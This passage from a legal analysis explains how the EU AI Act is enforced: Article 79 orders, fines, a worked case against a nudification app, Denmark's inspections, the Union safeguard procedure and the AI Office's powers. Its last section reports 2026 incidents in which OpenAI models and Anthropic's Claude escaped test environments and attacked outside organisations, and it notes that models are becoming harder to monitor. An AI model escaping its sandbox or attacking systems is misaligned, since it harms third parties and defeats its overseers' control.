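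Article 79(2) mentions these rights only for the order to correct, but Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order", which includes a later provisional measure. A cautious authority would therefore hear the operator again before imposing a ban. An authority could instead announce at the first hearing what it will do if the operator does not comply, and argue that the operator has already had a chance to respond. A court might accept this if nothing has changed, but probably not if the dispute is about whether the operator's repair was adequate.

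Fines are separate from the procedure, and an operator that corrects a breach on time may still have to pay one. Article 99 sets the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. The maximum for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the SME category, except for prohibited practices. For a prohibited practice, a medium-sized company with a turnover of €40 million can therefore be fined at most €2.8 million, while a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €35 million.

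Article 99 does not expressly list disobeying an Article 79 order among the breaches with a fixed maximum penalty, so the penalty depends on national law. The Danish act, for instance, makes it an offence to disobey an order or temporary ban issued under that act.

### A nudification app, step by step

Suppose a small firm sells access to an app that turns photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images. The firm built the app on another company's open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned systems intended to make such images of identifiable people without their consent.

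Even if the firm did not develop the model, it can be the system's provider if it offers the system under its own name or trademark, according to *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5* (2025), the main guidance on prohibited practices from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen). The guidance also confirms that the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. The Act still applies to the firm even though its customers are private individuals, who may themselves fall outside it.

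An inspector buys a subscription under a cover name and uploads a photograph of a volunteer. The app produces the image without asking whether the person shown has consented. The authority concludes that the app breaches Article 5 and informs the firm on Monday 11 January 2027. Assuming no public holidays, the case could proceed as follows.

| Step | One hearing | Two hearings | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|
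| Authority informs the firm of its finding | 11 January | 11 January | 11 January |
| First hearing period ends | 25 January | 25 January | Hearing follows later |
| Authority issues the order | 26 January | 26 January | 11 January |
| Deadline to comply | 16 February | 16 February | 14 January |
| Second hearing period ends | None | 3 March | None |
| Authority imposes the provisional measure | 17 February | 4 March | 15 January |

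The ordinary procedure takes a little over five weeks, or more than seven with a second hearing, and the evaluation before it may take much longer. During that time the app can keep producing images, and victims cannot easily remove them once they have spread.

The authority would therefore have good reason to treat the case as urgent. The Omnibus's recitals describe such systems as a severe risk and mention lasting psychological harm. Article 79 sets a maximum period for compliance but no minimum, so the authority could order the firm to act within three working days, as in the table, or even one. If it relied on urgency for both decisions, it could ban the app within a week and hear the firm afterwards. It would still need to explain why it could not wait ten working days, especially if it had spent months on the evaluation.

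Danish law allows even faster action. An authority there does not have to find a breach before it temporarily bans the supply of a system that it believes may pose a risk. The ban can last for as long as the authority needs to check the system's safety.

The firm could respond to the order by closing the app or by making it comply. Since the ban concerns images made without consent, a compliant app would need a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A box that the user ticks on that person's behalf would hardly be enough. For a firm with a turnover of €600,000, the maximum fine would be €42,000, so losing its EU customers might well cost it more.

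### Denmark's first inspections

Denmark had authorities in place for the prohibited practices by the 2 August 2025 deadline. The Agency for Digital Government supervises five of the eight original prohibitions, including those on manipulation and on inferring emotions at work. The data protection authority, Datatilsynet, is responsible for two more, and a separate body oversees the courts' administrative use of AI. The remaining prohibition, on real-time facial recognition and similar techniques in policing, does not apply in Denmark because of its opt-out from EU justice policy.

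In September 2026 the agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing is a sensible sector to inspect because call centres may use software to judge from employees' voices whether they sound bored or irritated, which the ban on inferring emotions at work would normally cover. Sales software could also raise questions about manipulation.

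The inspections are weak evidence that Article 79 works, because the agency did not need Article 79 to carry them out. Since August 2025, Danish law had allowed the agency to demand information, inspect premises and order compliance with Article 5. Any inspection that began before Article 79 started to apply on 2 August 2026 must have had another legal basis.

The Danish act may also need updating. It provides for orders and fines under points (a) to (g) of Article 5(1), but the Danish parliament passed it before points (ba) and (bb), the new bans on intimate and child sexual abuse material, existed. Although these points fall alphabetically within the range, a firm facing a fine could argue that the act does not refer to them clearly enough to support a punishment.

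Other parts of the Act had no Danish supervisor even after they began to apply. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that the government had not yet decided who would enforce the transparency rules, which include a requirement to label deepfakes. The previous government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Dansk Industri, a business organisation, objected that companies had to follow the rules without an authority to advise them.

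This could also limit an evaluation under Article 79. In principle the authority checks a system against the whole Act, so an inspector examining a nudification app should also check whether it labels its images. But if no authority is competent for the transparency rules, a Danish order based on missing labels could be challenged.

### Staff and expertise

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI technology, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product law. An inspectorate that has so far tested toys or lifts is unlikely to have all this expertise, and it will have to compete with AI companies to hire some of the people it needs.

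Authorities can get some outside help. They may consult the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the AI Act, although their governments may have to pay for the advice at the rate the Commission pays. The Commission can designate public laboratories as Union testing facilities, including for products that too few laboratories can test. Member States may also let their authorities recover the full cost of a case, including testing, from an operator whose product breaks the rules. But the authority has to pay for the investigation first, and it recovers nothing if the system complies.

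## How a national measure reaches the whole Union, and when the AI Office acts instead

A provisional measure applies only in the country whose authority imposed it. If Austria bans an app, people in Germany can still buy it. The AI Act therefore requires the Austrian authority to report its measure to the authorities in other member states, which have a fixed time to object. If nobody objects, those authorities have to follow the measure too.

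### What the other authorities learn

Other Member States may hear about a case before any ban. Under Article 79(3), if an authority considers that a breach extends beyond its territory, it must inform them and the Commission of the results of its evaluation and the actions it has ordered. This will nearly always apply to software offered online.

If the operator does not comply and the authority imposes a provisional measure, it must notify the Commission and the other Member States without undue delay. Under Article 79(6), the notification has to cover:

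- the identity of the AI system, its origin and its supply chain
- the alleged breach and the risk involved
- the nature and duration of the national measure
- the arguments that the operator put forward.

The authority must also indicate whether the non-compliance is due to one or more of four causes: a prohibited practice, a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements, a shortcoming in a harmonised standard or in the Commission's common specifications, or a breach of the transparency duties in Article 50. The deadlines are shorter if the authority names a prohibited practice, and naming a standard can lead to its revision.

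Some breaches fit none of the four. A hospital that lets untrained staff oversee a high-risk system would breach the deployer's duties in Article 26, which are separate from the requirements for the system itself. The authority could probably still notify a measure against the hospital, because the list does not limit which breaches Article 79 covers.

Product authorities already share a database for their cases. Under Article 16(6) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, an entry in it also counts as the notification that starts a safeguard procedure. If the risk is serious and its effects cross the border, the authority must also send an immediate alert through RAPEX, the Union's rapid exchange system, even if it has not yet acted but intends to.

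### If nobody objects

Another authority that disagrees with the measure must tell the Commission and the other Member States. If neither an authority nor the Commission objects within three months of receiving the notification (30 days for prohibited practices), the measure is "deemed justified". Article 79(9) then requires authorities to take appropriate restrictive measures of their own without undue delay, such as withdrawing the system from their markets.

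A ban can therefore spread across the Union without anyone at Union level examining it. The other authorities may not object because they agree, or only because they had nobody available to read the file. The provider can still challenge the measure in the national courts.

Other authorities may be able to act before the period ends, because Article 11(9) of the Market Surveillance Regulation already requires them to presume that the system is non-compliant. Article 16(7) goes further and requires them to take the necessary measures if the safeguard procedure has confirmed the original measure, or if no authority elsewhere has reached the opposite conclusion. Read literally, the second condition can be met on the first day. A provider would reply that the AI Act sets its own timetable and that the more specific rule prevails. An authority that wants to avoid this dispute can open its own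 evaluation, using the evidence that the first authority collected.

If an authority has investigated the system and found it lawful, its finding removes the presumption. But if it does not also object in time, the measure is still deemed justified, and the authority would then have to restrict a system it considers compliant.

An authority may need help from another Member State, for instance because the provider's offices are there. It can ask the authority there for information it cannot obtain itself, and the other authority has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. It can also ask that authority to take enforcement measures. The other authority may refuse if the request contains too little information, if it considers the request contrary to EU product law, or if complying would substantially impair its own work.

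### If somebody objects

The Union safeguard procedure begins when a market surveillance authority objects to a national measure or when the European Commission considers the measure contrary to Union law. The provider cannot start the procedure, but Article 81 requires the Commission to consult the operator and the authority that took the measure before deciding whether the measure is justified.

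The Commission has six months to decide, or 60 days for prohibited practices. Both periods run from the original notification, not from the objection. The period for objections runs from receipt of the notification, which will usually be the day it is sent if the authority uses the shared database.

Suppose the authority bans the nudification app on 17 February 2027 and the others receive the notification on 1 March. The table compares the resulting dates with those for an ordinary breach.

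| Step | Prohibited practice | Ordinary breach |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities and the Commission receive the notification | 1 March | 1 March |
| Last day for objections | 31 March | 1 June |
| Last day for the Commission's decision, if somebody objects | 30 April | 1 September |

A late objection leaves the Commission less time. If another authority objects on 10 March, the Commission has 51 days to consult everyone and decide, but if the objection arrives on 31 March, it has only 30. Thirty days may be enough for an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, but would be tight for a general image generator, because the Commission would have to judge whether the provider's safeguards were reasonable and adequate.

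Suppose the firm adds a box in which users confirm that the person shown has consented, and another Member State's authority considers this enough. The ban stays in force while the Commission examines the dispute, because Article 81 does not suspend it. If the Commission finds the ban justified, all Member States must take appropriate restrictive measures against the app and inform the Commission. If it finds the ban unjustified, the Member State that imposed it must withdraw it.

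Article 81 has no rule for what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. The national ban would presumably remain, but the other Member States would have no Commission decision to follow. A Member State could ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. If the Commission does issue a decision, the Member State concerned can ask the EU courts to annul it. The provider can do the same if the decision affects it directly and individually.

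If the measure is justified but the fault lies in a harmonised standard, the Commission applies Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, under which it can restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal. If it does, providers that follow the standard lose some or all of the presumption that their systems comply. With the melanoma software that failed patients with darker skin, this would affect every provider that had relied on the same test of overall accuracy.

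### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

National authorities cannot use Article 79 against every provider, because Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of AI systems.

The first consists of systems that run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many systems, where the model comes from the same provider or another company in the same corporate group. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI develops both the chatbot and the models behind it. The second consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Systems in this second category are included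 regardless of who developed the model.

The first group has exceptions for systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, and for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. It also has an exception for systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". The reference fits only the financial institutions, because a different paragraph covers police and border authorities. Legislators probably meant to exempt all three, since under the recitals, national authorities should keep responsibility where specific sectoral supervision exists.

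| Case | Who supervises |
|---|---|
| A developer's chatbot, running on its own model | AI Office |
| A start-up's companion app, running on another company's model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| Diagnostic software that is a medical device, running on its maker's own model | National authority |
| An employer that uses a developer's chatbot to rank applicants | National authority for the employer, AI Office for the developer |

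The national authority remains responsible for the nudification app because the firm built it on an unrelated company's model. If the firm trained its own general-purpose model and moved the app to it, the AI Office would become responsible, even though the app would do the same thing as before.

### How the AI Office handles a case

The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, but Articles 75a to 75d regulate how it uses them. It can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, even if it does not suspect that the system presents a risk. It may act on its own initiative or on a complaint.

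The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, though it can ask the Court of Justice to review that decision. The AI Office can also order access to a system, make a company preserve data, and inspect its premises in the Union. Where national law requires a court's approval for an inspection, the court may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the investigation is necessary.

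A company can offer commitments to end the case, for example to add a filter and have outsiders test it. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information.

Without such a settlement, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain the measures it is considering before formally establishing a breach. Its final decision can order the company to comply within a "reasonable period", whereas a national authority could allow no more than 15 working days. The decision can also impose the fines in Article 99. The maximum fine for disobeying an order is fixed at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, unlike under the national procedure. To force a company to comply, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average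 daily income or turnover for each day.

National authorities have a smaller role in these cases. The AI Office must notify the authority responsible for a national market before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system there, but it does not need that authority's consent. An authority with well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and must give reasons if it will not.

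Suppose an authority makes such a request on 1 March 2027 about a large developer's chatbot that produces nude images of real people. The AI Office could take until 1 July to reply, and an investigation might begin only then. By that date, an uncontested national ban on the small firm's app would already have been binding across the Union for three months. The AI Office can act sooner. According to a recital, it may order the ordinary corrective actions in Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, but it may not use its general powers to get around the specific safeguards. It is therefore uncertain how quickly it could withdraw a system in an emergency.

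### Whether Member States can object to its decisions

A Member State that disagrees with the AI Office might try to use Article 81, which allows objections to measures taken by market surveillance authorities. The recitals give the AI Office "the same role and responsibility as a market surveillance authority", so the Member State could argue that the Office's powers should be subject to the same checks.

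The wording of Article 81 makes this hard to defend. It covers a "national measure", and if the measure is unjustified, "the Member State concerned" must withdraw it. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission would also rule on its own decision. One purpose of the safeguard procedure is to extend a national measure to the other countries, which is unnecessary if the AI Office has already acted for all of them.

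The better view is that only the EU courts can review these decisions. Member States can bring an action for annulment without showing that a decision affects them individually. The company can also sue, and the Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Going to court does not normally suspend the decision, but a judge can order a suspension. It is much less clear what a Member State could do if it finds the AI Office's reasons for not acting unconvincing.

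### Arguments for and against centralising

These cases are handled centrally mainly because the fault in a chatbot often lies in its underlying model, which only the Commission may supervise. If the chatbot and the model had separate supervisors, a national authority might order a change to the chatbot that its provider could make only by retraining the model. A single decision also protects companies from conflicting national orders, and small countries don't have to enforce the rules against some of the largest companies in the world.

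For platforms, the recitals add that the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act and can coordinate its enforcement with that of the AI Act. This advantage is limited because the Commission can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees.

One argument against centralising enforcement is delay. People in one country may suffer harm while their own authority can only write to the AI Office and wait. Centralising also removes a check, because a national authority can open its own case if another is too lenient, but nobody else can act if the AI Office is. The Commission is also a political body that negotiates trade with the countries where many of these companies are based, so it may face pressure that an independent regulator would not.

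How much the AI Office can do depends heavily on its staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the annual budget. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, borrow investigators from national authorities that agree, and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These options will help with individual cases, but its own staff still have to choose and run them.

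Having the AI Office act instead of national authorities seems justified when the fault is in the model. It is harder to defend when the provider could fix the fault by changing only the chatbot, especially if a national authority has already found it.

### Models, and the incidents of 2026

Article 93 gives the Commission separate powers over general-purpose models themselves. It can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawing a model could affect every company that has built a system on it, whereas a measure under Article 79 or 75 concerns a particular system.

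These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after two incidents drew public attention to them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern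 mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has not announced any use of these powers.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary.

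Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December 2026).

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies could reply that this duty does not cover unreleased models. A case under Article 79 would be even weaker, because the Act generally does not apply to testing AI systems before they reach the market.
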